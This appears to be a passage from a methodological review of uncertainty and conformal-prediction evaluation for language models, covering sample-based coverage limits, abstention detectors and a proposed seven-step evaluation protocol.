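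### When the right answer is never a candidate

A multiple-choice question always has the right answer among its options. For open-ended questions, researchers usually build the prediction set from the model's own samples. If the right answer is "The Kentuckian" but the model answers "The Gangster" every time, no threshold can add the right answer to the set. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) calls the assumption that the right answer is among the samples unrealistic.

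Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, measured how much this matters. For each question, a model wrote five clarified versions and gave ten answers to each. Azizi grouped the 50 answers by meaning and built the sets from these groups, with a target of 90%. These are the results for an easier and a harder set of factual questions:

| Model | Questions | Right answer among the samples | Coverage | Average set size |
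|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | TriviaQA | 81% | 81% | 1.82 |
| | SimpleQA | 37% | 37% | 1.77 |
| Ministral 3 8B | TriviaQA | 81% | 81% | 2.27 |
| | SimpleQA | 34% | 34% | 2.31 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | TriviaQA | 68% | 68% | 1.74 |
| | SimpleQA | 21% | 21% | 1.66 |

Across three models and six datasets, only two of the 18 combinations reached 90% coverage. In 16 of the 18, coverage equalled the share of questions whose right answer was among the samples, so the sets included the right answer whenever it was sampled. Set size barely changed on the harder questions. Qwen's sets were slightly smaller on SimpleQA than on TriviaQA, even though they missed the right answer more than three times as often. Comparing set sizes is therefore safe only after checking that coverage is equal.

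A larger model helped only a little. On the same questions, the samples included the right answer 61% of the time for the Qwen model with eight billion parameters and 66% of the time for the one with 32 billion. These figures also depend on a correctness function, since Azizi used rules such as word overlap to decide whether a sample matched the reference answer.

One solution is to let the system abstain. Azizi trained a detector to add an "abstain" label to a set when the right answer was probably missing, and counted the label as a success if the answer was in fact missing. This raised average coverage to 92%. But the detector added the label to 46% of sets, and on average the right answer was missing from only 57% of those. A system that abstained on every question would flag every missing answer, so this kind of coverage is hard to interpret without the abstention rate.

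### A minimal protocol

The following protocol is a synthesis of these measures and of the evidence on labels. None of these papers proposes it as a standard.

1. **Declare the target.** Liang and colleagues recommend separating what a score should predict from the rule that decides whether an answer meets it. In one of Agnimo and colleagues' datasets, a true statement counts as an error if the documents in the prompt don't support it. A score could be good at finding such statements and bad at finding false ones, or the reverse.
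2. **Verify the labels.** Use an exact check where one exists. Otherwise, have people mark a random sample and compare their results with the automatic labels for every method in the test.
3. **Report performance relative to chance.** The rejection ratio based on errors left has a fixed zero and a known link to the AUROC. Agnimo and colleagues also include answer length as a baseline, which shows whether a method adds anything to a trivial score. Ielanskyi and colleagues suggest summarising many tests with an Elo rating, as in chess. That is convenient for ranking methods, but it has no fixed zero, so even a group of poor methods would have a leader.
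4. **Count the errors among the most confident answers.** Choose the share of answers that the filter will accept before looking at the results. If 300 accepted answers contain no errors, a researcher can conclude with about 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%.
5. **Measure calibration separately.** The rejection ratio depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't show whether 90% means 90%. Any rescaling should use different answers from the test.
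6. **Give intervals.** Agnimo and colleagues draw 1,000 random samples from their test data, with repetition, and recompute each measure. To compare two methods, they use the same samples for both, so that the luck of the draw affects both alike.
7. **Test on a different kind of question.** Keep the threshold and all settings from the original data and mark a new set of answers. Ou and colleagues found that how well methods worked depended on the type of task and on whether the model reasoned before answering.

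Ielanskyi and colleagues propose a version of the last test that needs no marked answers: uncertainty should not fall when a researcher garbles a question or takes it from an unfamiliar source. Without marked answers, though, the test can't show whether the threshold still works, because a score could rise on every unfamiliar question and still miss most of the new errors.

Mariya's study already covers most of this list. It uses an official exam key and reports chance levels, calibration errors, intervals and errors among confident answers. When Qwen answered only the 20% of English questions it was most confident about, its error rate fell from 44% to 10%. But Mariya set every conformal threshold with questions from the same exam collection as the test. Applying the threshold from the English questions to the Arabic ones would have shown whether the coverage holds when the exam changes.
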